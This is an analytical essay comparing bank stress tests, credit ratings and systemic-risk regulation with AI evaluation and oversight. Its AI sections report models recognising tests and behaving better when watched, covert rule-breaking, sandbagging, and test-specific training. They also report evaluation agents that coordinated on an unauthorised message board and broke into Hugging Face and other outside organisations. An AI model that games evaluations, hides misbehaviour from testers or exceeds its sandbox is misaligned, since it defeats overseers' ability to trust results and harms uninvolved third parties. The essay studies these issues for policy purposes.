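Based on the figures they reported at the time, both companies passed the test comfortably in all 24 quarters it was in use. The last of those quarters ended on June 30, 2008, and the government took over both companies ten weeks later.

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Meanwhile, borrowers' behaviour changed. In the older data, someone who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio had risen to 16 in the newer data. At the end of 2007, even with the true path of house prices, OFHEO's model would have predicted that about 0.5% of the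 mortgages would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2%.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO used the path of house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, when they fell 11% from peak to trough. In the crisis, prices fell 18% nationwide. Prices in OFHEO's scenario even rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become most likely to default.

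Frame and colleagues reran the test with better models and with the actual fall in prices to see how much each fault mattered. The table shows when projected losses would first have exceeded 0.45% of the mortgages, the minimum capital the law required for mortgages that the companies guaranteed.

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| As published, never updated | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
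| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Updated, with added data such as credit scores and local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO's own version would have given a warning in the quarter when the companies collapsed. The best version would have given one two years earlier, but its designers already knew what had gone wrong.

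Even that version, like OFHEO's, covered only mortgages already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. As late as 2005, the best model would have shown both companies to be healthy. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future business, because any assumption about it would be speculative.

Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO simply for choosing a scenario that turned out too mild. A test harsh enough to make failure impossible would have required so much capital that the cost might have outweighed the benefit. They are more critical of the law, which required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. OFHEO therefore published every equation and number, and its acting director told Congress that the model "can't be a black box". Changing any of them meant another round of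 public comment and a fight with two companies that spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Congress also controlled OFHEO's budget, and in 2005 it made part of the money conditional on replacing the director, who had been investigating Fannie Mae's accounts.

Publication also let Fannie and Freddie see which risks the formula left out and take more of them without needing more capital. Outside scrutiny did not make up for this, because the experts who could read the whole model in 2002 mostly admired it.

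### The Federal Reserve opens its models

Until recently, the Federal Reserve kept much of its own stress test model secret. Banks complained for years that the results were unpredictable, and in 2024 they sued. The Federal Reserve (2025) then proposed letting the public comment on its models and scenarios. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that the plan included publishing the equations, variables and assumptions.

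The Federal Reserve approved its final rules on stress test reform by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, had said that the changes would end an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*).

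The Federal Reserve will also average each bank's two most recent results, starting in 2028. If the example bank's buffer was 3.5% last year and its latest test gives 5.5%, its requirement would be 13.5 instead of 15. A bank whose loans had become riskier would therefore get an extra year to raise half of the additional capital. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Federal Reserve expects the new rules to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements while leaving their overall level about the same.

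Governor Michael Barr voted against the final rules. In February, he had warned in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that putting the models out for public comment would make the tests stagnate. There is some evidence for this, since the Board that month froze banks' buffers at their existing levels until 2027 while it considered comments on the models. As a result, this year's test will not change any bank's capital requirement.

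OFHEO's history also supports him, but the two cases differ. OFHEO used the same scenario for the life of its rule, whereas the Federal Reserve plans a new one each year. The Federal Reserve also does not depend on Congress for its annual budget. One of the new rules makes the test harder to prepare for, because banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks and only the one that costs them more will count. The first real sign of stagnation would be a year in which the Federal Reserve knew that a model was out of date but delayed fixing it because of the comment process.

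### Ratings that issuers paid for

Before 2008, many investors relied on credit rating agencies such as Moody's, which graded bonds by how likely they were to default. Many pension funds and other institutions could buy only bonds with high grades. The bank selling a bond paid the agency to rate it. A handful of large banks put together most of the complicated mortgage bonds, so an agency that was too strict risked losing a lot of business.

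Agencies also advised banks on how to build the bonds. Suppose a bank has a pool of mortgages worth 100, and the agency's model predicts losses of at most 20 even in a severe recession. The bank can sell 80 worth of bonds rated triple-A, the top grade, because other investors have agreed to take the first 20 of losses. If the bank knows the model, it can replace some of the mortgages with riskier ones that pay more interest, without changing the model's prediction, and still sell 80 worth of triple-A bonds.

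The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's rated 30 mortgage-related securities triple-A every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. After the crisis, regulators stopped rating agencies from rating products they had helped design, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

OFHEO and the rating agencies both made the mistake of using models that the people they were judging could study in advance. The rating agencies also lost money when they gave a strict rating.

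### Who examines an AI model

Developers run most evaluations of frontier models themselves. They also hire contractors, and they let some nonprofits and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models before release. Mehta notes that these outsiders often get less access than the developer's own testers. A tester who can only prompt a model may miss something that a tester with access to its internal workings would find.

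| | US bank stress test | Credit rating before 2008 | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The Federal Reserve | A private agency | Mostly the developer, sometimes outsiders |
| Who pays | The Federal Reserve, partly from fees on large banks | The bond's issuer | The developer for its own staff and contractors; governments and donors for some outsiders |
| What the firm knows beforehand | The scenario and, under the new rules, the models | Much of the method | Everything about its own tests, varying amounts about others |
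| What follows from a bad result | A formula raises the capital requirement | Many institutions can't buy the bond | Mostly whatever the developer decides |

On the first two rows of the table, AI evaluation looks more like credit rating than like stress testing. A contractor that reports awkward findings may worry about losing the next contract, and an unpaid tester about losing access. A developer may be the first victim of its own model, which gives it a stronger reason than a bond issuer had to want honest results. But the race described earlier also gives it a reason to cut tests short.

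The last row shows what is probably the most important difference from banking. Developers write their own safety policies and can rewrite them. These policies usually name thresholds, such as a model being able to give serious help to someone making a weapon, and describe what the developer will do if a model reaches them. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but Mehta points out that the rules largely don't cover tools a developer builds purely for internal use. He adds that neither of the US agencies he would put in charge can currently force a developer to report an incident.

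He proposes a more automatic system. A model's ordinary requirements would depend on its average score over recent weeks or months, so that a developer could not escape them with one good result. But if an evaluation showed that the model had crossed a danger threshold announced in advance, the controls would tighten immediately. The Federal Reserve's new averaging rule has no such override for banks, which need it less because a loan book rarely becomes much more dangerous overnight.

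### Keeping the questions secret

Some AI evaluations already use a form of secrecy. In a held-out test, the tester keeps the questions from the developer so that nobody can train the model on them. Otherwise the model might learn the answers without any change in the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Bank supervisors can make a stress test harder to game by measuring a bank's loans on a fixed date and publishing the scenario later, when the bank can no longer change what it held. This has become harder now that the Federal Reserve is more open about its scenarios. It published a draft of its 2026 scenarios in October 2025, and a bank that learns early that a scenario is harsh on commercial property loans has time to sell some of them.

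That reaction isn't always bad. A bank that sells its commercial property loans will lose less if commercial property collapses. But it's a problem if the bank replaces them with equally risky assets that lose little in the test's scenario, as banks did when they moved into risky assets with low risk weights.

AI developers have a similar choice. If a published test shows that a model helps users write malicious software, the developer can make the model safer by training it to refuse such requests in general. Or it can train the model only on requests that closely resemble those in the test, which will improve the score even if the model doesn't learn to refuse anything else. An outsider can't tell from the score which the developer did, but can find out by using a separate test that has been kept secret from the developer.

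Keeping a test secret is harder in AI than in banking. The Federal Reserve could run its hidden model on its own computers, using data banks had sent in. Someone testing an AI model usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to read them. The tester can write new questions each time, get a contractual promise that nobody will look at them, or run the AI model somewhere the developer can't see. New questions are expensive to write and make it harder to compare results from year to year.

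Regulators could avoid OFHEO's mistake by publishing what a test measures, what counts as failing and what happens to developers who fail, while keeping the individual questions secret and changing them often. Developers would know what they had to achieve without knowing the questions in advance. But the rules must let the regulator change the questions without asking permission each time.

### When the model recognises the test

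A bank's managers might behave differently because a supervisor is examining the bank, although its mortgages will not. Cornett and colleagues (2020), in *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests*, found that banks facing the tests cut their dividends and share buybacks below those of other banks in the quarter before a test, and paid out more than the others in the rest of the year. An advanced AI model, like the managers and unlike the mortgages, might behave differently because it is being tested.

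In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information from the user. They then trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult a set of written principles against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it.

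The researchers could also read the reasoning that the model wrote before it answered, which often included remarks that the situation might be a test. To see whether this affected the model's behaviour, they altered how much of the reasoning was about being tested. The model acted covertly less often when its reasoning described the situation as a test than when it did not. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

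A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real and never when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, the tester will measure:

10% × (1 − *a*)

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 10% |

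Going from the second row to the third looks like a tenfold improvement in safety, and nothing has improved. (This assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it sometimes did, it would behave a little better in real use as well.)

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can recognise tests. They mixed records of tests with records of real use and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% by chance.

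Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated safety audit. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model's internal activity linked to that suspicion, it sometimes behaved worse. In February 2026, the company's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* reported that Apollo Research had seen no flagrant misbehaviour in its initial testing of that model. But the model often said it was probably being tested, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought the results would provide little evidence either way.

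The 13% figure and similar counts include only cases in which a model says it suspects a test, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. In tests of dangerous abilities, the error can also go in the opposite direction, so that a developer thinks a model is less capable than it is. Mehta cites experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised, which researchers call sandbagging.

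Evaluations are still useful. If a model misbehaves even when it detects signs of a test, that is strong evidence of a problem. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety, and it gets weaker as models become better at detecting tests. Testers can make their tests more realistic and study the model's internal activity. They can also monitor its behaviour after release, though some of the harm may have happened by then.

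### No common unit of loss

In the 2009 stress test, supervisors calculated how much more capital, if any, each bank needed. Bank of America was $34 billion short, and raising that amount would fix the problem. The supervisors could also add up the shortfalls of the ten banks that needed capital and check whether the Treasury could cover them.

An AI evaluation might show that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, or gave useful answers to 60% of a set of questions about dangerous viruses. Neither figure can be converted into expected deaths or dollar losses, and the two can't be added together. Someone still has to decide what score is too high and how much protection would make the model acceptable, and sensible people could disagree about both.

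Scenarios are also harder to choose for AI evaluations, because testers have no past AI catastrophe to base them on. OFHEO had a real regional housing slump to work from and still chose a scenario that was too mild.

A common unit would help, but it wouldn't guarantee an accurate result. OFHEO measured everything in dollars and was still wrong about how many borrowers would default by a factor of four or five. The unit made the mistake easy to identify afterwards, so researchers could work out exactly which assumptions had failed. A bare "low risk" rating for an AI model is difficult to prove wrong until somebody gets hurt.

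### The evaluation that attacked Hugging Face

A bank supervisor can rerun a stress test with different house prices without causing any defaults, because the test is only a calculation. Publishing the results can still frighten depositors, which is why the Treasury's offer mattered in 2009. An AI evaluation usually requires running the actual model and letting it act, so the test itself can do damage.

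That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could perform cyberattacks. Between July 11 and July 13, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that had no part in it. OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

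METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on another company's computers, apparently more to find out how the evaluation was scored than to steal the answers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not have to search for their examiner's formula, because the government had published it.

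OpenAI later paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That was a serious step for a company competing with other developers, but OpenAI chose to pause and decided for how long. No rule determined what consequences the developer should face for the test result.

The incident also exposes a conflict between making evaluations realistic and making them safe to run. Giving a model realistic tools, data and connections to other systems makes a test harder for it to recognise, but the connections also give it more ways to reach the outside world if the isolation fails. A sealed and obviously artificial test is safer, but good behaviour in it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Testers can get some of both benefits by building convincing copies of real systems inside a sealed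 network, though a developer hurrying towards a release may not want to spend the time and money.

A regulator that required more evaluations would also need rules for running them safely, including how closely developers must monitor them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not work out until July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

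## When many firms fail together

Stress tests assess one bank at a time, just as evaluations assess one AI model at a time. But a bank that looks safe on its own can fail because of what other banks own or owe, or how they react.

### Why safe-looking banks fail together

Banks can fail together because they own the same assets. The toy bank's forced sale ruined a second bank that had never dealt with it but held the same bonds. Before 2008, highly rated mortgage bonds needed little capital and paid slightly more than other safe assets, so many banks bought them. An examiner at any one of these banks would have seen a sensible portfolio, but it was dangerous because so many other banks had chosen it too. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) models how distress spreads between investment funds through overlapping portfolios.

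Banks can also rely on the same models. If they all measure risk in a similar way, a fall in prices makes every bank's portfolio look riskier on the same day, so they all try to sell. Moody's ratings had a similar effect before 2008, because every investor who trusted them repeated the agency's mistake about mortgage bonds.

Finally, loans and swaps link banks directly, so one bank's losses can spread to others. The swaps AIG sold exposed its customers to its losses in the same way. But links also let banks share losses. Suppose five banks each have capital of 5, and one loses 15. With no links, that bank fails alone. If the five have agreed to share every loss equally, each loses 3 and they all survive.

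| Loss at one bank | Banks that fail without links | Banks that fail if they share losses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | None (each loses 3) |
| 40 | 1 | All 5 (each loses 8) |

In the example, sharing stops helping once the loss exceeds 25, the five banks' total capital. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi found a similar threshold in 2015 when they modelled banks that lend to one another without collateral. According to *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of this research, their threshold depends on the system's total spare cash. The safest network links every bank to every other if shocks are mostly small, but has no links if large shocks are likely. *Networks* (2016) applies this reasoning to the 2008 crisis, when mortgage losses were large and a dense network of swaps and other contracts spread them widely.

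### What correlation changes

AI developers could fail together too, but that doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of failing over some period. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If five firms each have a 2% chance of failing and their risks are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.02⁵, or about one in 312 million. If their risks are perfectly correlated, either all of them fail or none do, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all five fail are both 2%.

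| How the developers' risks are related | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | Almost never |
| Half shared | 5.9% | 1% |
| Perfectly correlated | 2% | 2% |

In the half-shared case, the five developers have a 1% chance of failing together from a common cause, such as a flaw in software they all use. Each developer's own risks bring its total chance of failure to 2%.

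A banking crisis resembles the case in which all five fail. If one bank fails and the other four are healthy, they can usually take over its customers, so a supervisor has good reason to want banks that differ from one another. One failure is enough to cause an AI catastrophe. If one developer's model helps somebody start a deadly epidemic, people still die even if the four other models would have refused. Diversity therefore reduces the risk that all the developers fail at once, but it doesn't protect against a single disastrous failure.

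To prevent even one disaster, regulators have to make each developer safer. If five developers each had an independent 2% risk of failure, cutting each risk to 1% would lower the chance of at least one failure from 9.6% to 4.9%.

Regulators still have reasons not to want developers to be alike. The example holds each developer's risk at 2%, but a flaw in shared software would raise the risk for every developer using it. Several failures at once could also do more harm than one, because emergency teams would have to deal with all of them and might have no trustworthy AI system to help.

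Fewer developers would also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Vipra and Korinek see a trade-off. If the whole economy relies on one or two models, a fault in either affects everyone. But a developer with few rivals is under less pressure to release models early and may take more account of their dangers.

### Safeguards with the same blind spot

Similarity is more clearly dangerous among the safeguards on a single system, because it raises the chance of a single disaster. Suppose a developer uses two AI models to check the actions of a third, and each checker misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same dangerous action only 1% of the time. If they have identical blind spots, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second checker adds no protection.

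*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and examines cases where both models in a pair were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
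| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. When the researchers used models to grade other models, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

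Random guessing is a low benchmark for agreement, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they estimated how often the two would agree by chance, using the pair's error rates and how often other models chose the same wrong answers. Most pairs agreed more often than the estimate.

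They then looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a file-compression program. If two models' answers shrink much more when compressed together than separately, the models share patterns in how they construct text. To remove the effect of using the same characters, the researchers compared the results with scrambled versions of the same text. Pairs that differed most on this measure had 48% less excess agreement on wrong answers than the most similar pairs. How much the answers differed in meaning barely predicted excess agreement.

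A regulator could use this method without seeing inside a model. But Tieman and Markou did not test whether picking dissimilar models would make a developer's system safer.

### How much a second opinion is worth

Correlated errors reduce the value of asking more than one model. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

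n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At the models' average correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A prediction market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

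A developer can know the correlation between every pair of its models and still not know how often all of them will fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as they would be if the models were independent. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the joint failures directly. He gave 330 maths questions to 67 models from 21 providers, and on 17 of them, or 5.2%, every model was wrong. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model at once, as in the half-shared case above. If a share *s* of questions does this, and each of *m* models independently gets a share *r* of the others wrong, they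 all fail on:

s + (1 − s) × rᵐ

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves *s* unchanged. Chen notes that models used to price bundles of loans have the same weakness. They also estimate joint losses from pairwise correlations, so they give too little weight to the case where almost everything defaults together.

Seventeen questions is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Every model would also appear to fail a question whose official answer was wrong. But the form of the test seems to matter. At least one model got each of 79 science questions right when Chen provided multiple-choice answers, but all the models got the same 10 questions wrong after he removed the choices. Developers who measure their safeguards with multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how often those safeguards fail together.

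Attackers can exploit the same similarity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models had a similar structure. It also cites a study in which twelve models wrote code for 224 problems. Programs from different models tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

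These are good reasons to doubt that one AI model can reliably check another. They are much weaker evidence that several developers will cause catastrophes together, because two models that make the same algebra mistake may not both help someone make a weapon.

### How developers are linked

The similarities have several possible sources. Mehta lists channels that a regulator could monitor, just as bank supervisors monitor loans between banks and the assets that banks hold in common. The table includes most of these channels, with an example of how each could cause trouble for several developers.

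| What developers share | How one problem could affect several of them |
|---|---|
| Base models and designs | Developers that build on the same published model inherit its hidden faults |
| Training data | Someone plants harmful material on a website that they all copy |
| Cloud providers | An intruder at one provider steals several developers' models |
| Evaluation suites | A danger missing from the usual tests goes unnoticed everywhere |
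| Contractors and software tools | One supplier makes the same mistake for all its clients |
| Staff | People who change jobs take the same methods and assumptions with them |

Some of these links also make developers safer. An engineer who moves to a rival may bring a better way to contain a model, and a shared test can expose the same fault at every developer that uses it. As in the bank network, links that help developers cope with small problems can also spread large ones.

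Mehta wants a government coordinator to look for signs that several developers have the same problem. One sign would be a technique for getting around safety training that works on models from two or more developers within a set period. Another would be several developers crossing the same danger threshold at about the same time. Any one developer may know only about its own case. Mehta admits that banking regulators needed decades of reports before they could measure the links between banks, and that nobody yet collects comparable data on AI.

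### One contractor, four developers

In 2026 a single contractor's mistake led to breaches by models from four developers. The contractor, Irregular, is an Israeli startup with about 45 employees that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, usually on practice networks cut off from the internet. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that a configuration error gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta internet access, and that the models broke into outside organisations. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Google as the fourth developer. OpenAI's case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

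The models used a connection that was already open rather than breaking out of a secure system, and they generally assumed the real computers they found were part of the exercise, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A shared mistake can therefore give many models the opportunity to do harm without most of them doing any.

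Besides sharing a contractor, the developers each had a model that could attack a real organisation and did so when it had the opportunity. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, attributed the breaches to both his company's error and the models' unexpected behaviour. Irregular can correct its settings for all its clients at once, but each developer has to work on its own model's behaviour.

Irregular told the four developers about the breaches in late July, but they disclosed their cases publicly at different times, with Google last, in September. On August 7, before Google's case was public, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quoted an Irregular spokesperson who called the three known incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients had been affected. A week later, Irregular published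 an account of its mistakes that did not give the total number of breaches.

If developers had been required to report such breaches promptly, Mehta's coordinator could have matched the cases and warned Irregular's other clients before the public knew about any of them. The known breaches were far from catastrophic, but a more capable model given the same accidental access could do much more damage.

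### A buffer that rises in a boom

Bank regulators also try to act before a shared danger turns into a failure. In a credit boom borrowers can easily refinance, so few of them default and every bank looks safe while debts build up throughout the economy. Basel III allows regulators to require additional capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, during the boom and remove the requirement when trouble comes. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) puts the buffer at between 0 and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. For the example bank with risk-weighted assets of 150, the highest rate would add 3.75 to its capital requirement. Once regulators removed the buffer requirement, the bank could lose 3.75 without having to sell assets to restore its ratio, so fewer banks would join a fire sale.

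To decide when to raise the buffer, regulators compare the private sector's total debt, as a share of national output, with its long-run trend. If debt is 170% of output and the trend is 160%, the credit-to-GDP gap is 10 percentage points. The gap is only a guide, because a wide one might reflect a dangerous boom or healthy growth in banking, but regulators have to explain their decision in relation to a figure that everyone can see.

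Mehta proposes a similar guide for AI, called the Capability Surge Index. It measures how fast the total of developers' ECAR scores has been rising. These scores are his estimates of how much damage each developer's models could do. He adds two measures that respond faster, which are whether models have crossed danger thresholds announced in advance and how quickly they are improving on standard tests of long, independent tasks. Controls on every designated developer would tighten when the index rises quickly and relax when progress slows.

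The ECAR total could fail to show a surge because it measures autonomy relative to the industry. If every developer doubled its models' autonomy, the total would not rise unless they had also used more computing power in training. The two faster measures might still detect the change.

The index might also do little to discourage racing. If tighter controls cost five developers $1 billion each, the one that caused the surge would pay only a fifth of the total and keep all of its lead. The limits on its own model, which are separate from the index, would add to its costs.

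A more basic objection is that credit booms develop over years, while AI capabilities can change in weeks or months. Mehta accepts this and would measure progress over periods of weeks to a few quarters. Even that could be too slow. Suppose capabilities double every four months, the index covers the previous three months, and officials need another three to collect reports and agree on a response. By the time officials tighten controls, capabilities will be 2.8 times what they were when the surge began. This is why Mehta would tighten controls immediately when a model crosses a danger threshold.

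The case for relaxing controls is also weaker in AI. Regulators release a bank's buffer in a crisis because the bank needs the capital to absorb losses, but in an AI emergency, developers would need tighter controls. Mehta would instead relax controls in calm periods, but a slowdown in progress doesn't make existing models less dangerous. He makes a better political argument that governments may be more willing to keep rules that can loosen as well as tighten. But a regulator could loosen the rules when researchers find better ways to control the models, without waiting for progress to slow.

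### Two definitions in European law

European law uses "systemic risk" for both finance and AI, but with different meanings. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare the two. The 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the wider economy. The EU AI Act's definition starts from the most advanced general-purpose AI models. To count as systemic, a risk must:

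- be specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities";
- have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the models.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Mehta's hypothetical Model X exceeds that threshold by a factor of 30. A code of practice published in July 2025 names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

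One developer's model could therefore pose a systemic risk under the AI Act even if every other developer's models were safe. In finance, a bank's failure is systemic only if it disrupts the wider system. Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act gets the concept wrong because it defines systemic risk by the properties of individual models, while research on systemic risk in finance focuses on how firms interact. They point out that several models trained on similar data could fail in the same way, and that a less advanced model could do widespread harm if enough institutions relied on it.

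Hacker and colleagues are right about the concept of systemic risk, but for catastrophic risk the Act's focus on individual models makes sense, since a single model can cause a catastrophe. Their criticism of the phrase "most advanced" is more serious. When developers release better models, an older one could lose its classification without becoming any safer, much as Model X's score could fall because a rival released something more autonomous. Hacker and colleagues suggest defining systemic risk without reference to the frontier, then setting separate thresholds to determine which models the rules cover.

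The Act places its main duties to manage systemic risk on the developers of these models. A contractor such as Irregular doesn't have those duties unless it develops such a model itself, even though its mistake affected four developers. Mehta would apply his strictest standards to major suppliers of computing power as well as to developers, but those standards would not cover Irregular either.

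## Closing a failing firm or a dangerous model

Some banks fail even under close supervision, so governments also prepare to close them. Ordinary bankruptcy doesn't suit a bank because the court stops creditors from collecting while it works out who gets what, and a bank's creditors include depositors who need their money for wages and rent. Regulators therefore use a faster procedure called resolution. They try to keep deposits available and payments running, make the owners and investors take the losses, and stop the failure from spreading to other banks.

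### Turning debt into capital

The Dodd-Frank Act requires large US financial firms to write resolution plans, or living wills, which set out how they could fail without harming the financial system. If ordinary bankruptcy would still be too dangerous, the FDIC can take over the failing parent company and wind it down, using temporary emergency funding. The law professor Jeffery Zhang points out in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation* that fifteen years after the act passed, regulators had never used either tool.

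Many resolution plans depend on debt that converts to capital. Suppose the toy bank has 95 of debt, including 10 of bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble, and its assets then lose 8 in value.

| | Assets | Debts | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After the loss | 92 | 95 | −3 |
| After the bonds convert | 92 | 85 | 7 |

The regulator cancels the old shares, so the old owners lose their 5. The bondholders give up a claim of 10 and get a bank with capital of 7, so they lose 3. Depositors lose nothing, and the bank doesn't have to sell anything. Some bonds become worthless instead. The bank still ends up with capital of 7, but the old owners keep the bank unless the regulator cancels their shares too.

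### Lending in a run

Conversion makes a bank solvent but gives it no cash, and frightened depositors may still withdraw their money. In the run described at the start, they withdrew 30 from a bank that had 10 in cash. The bank had to sell bonds at a 20% discount to raise the rest, which used up all its capital. A lender of last resort can prevent such a loss. Suppose the central bank lends the toy bank 20 and takes bonds worth 25 as collateral. The bank pays its depositors and is left with assets of 90, debts of 85 and its capital of 5 intact. It can repay the loan when the panic is over.

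In 1873, the journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic advice that central banks should lend freely to solvent firms, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. A central bank can promise to do this on almost any scale because it creates the money it lends. The promise alone may prevent a run, since depositors who believe their bank can always pay have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

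### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology startups and had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Zhang notes that more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. On March 9, 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Two days later, the US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including the uninsured ones. The Federal Reserve also opened an emergency facility that lent to other banks against the face value of their bonds, so a bank could borrow 100 against a bond with a face value of 100 that would sell for only 85. These terms were more generous than Bagehot recommended. Shareholders in Silicon Valley Bank lost their investment, and regulators charged other banks for the cost of protecting its uninsured depositors.

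Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, was losing deposits at the same time. Under its resolution plan, Swiss regulators would have converted its bonds into shares, as in the table, and left it with new owners. Instead, on March 19 they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for about 3 billion francs. They also made about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds worthless. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets, after UBS absorbed the first 5 billion. It also guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans to Credit Suisse. UBS gave up both guarantees that August, and they had cost taxpayers nothing.

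Some analysts consider this an orderly success. Investors took heavy losses, customers could still use their accounts and no other large bank collapsed. Zhang calls it a bailout. He thinks that authorities improvise whenever confidence vanishes, and that the Swiss did not use their finished plan because nobody wanted to test it during a panic.

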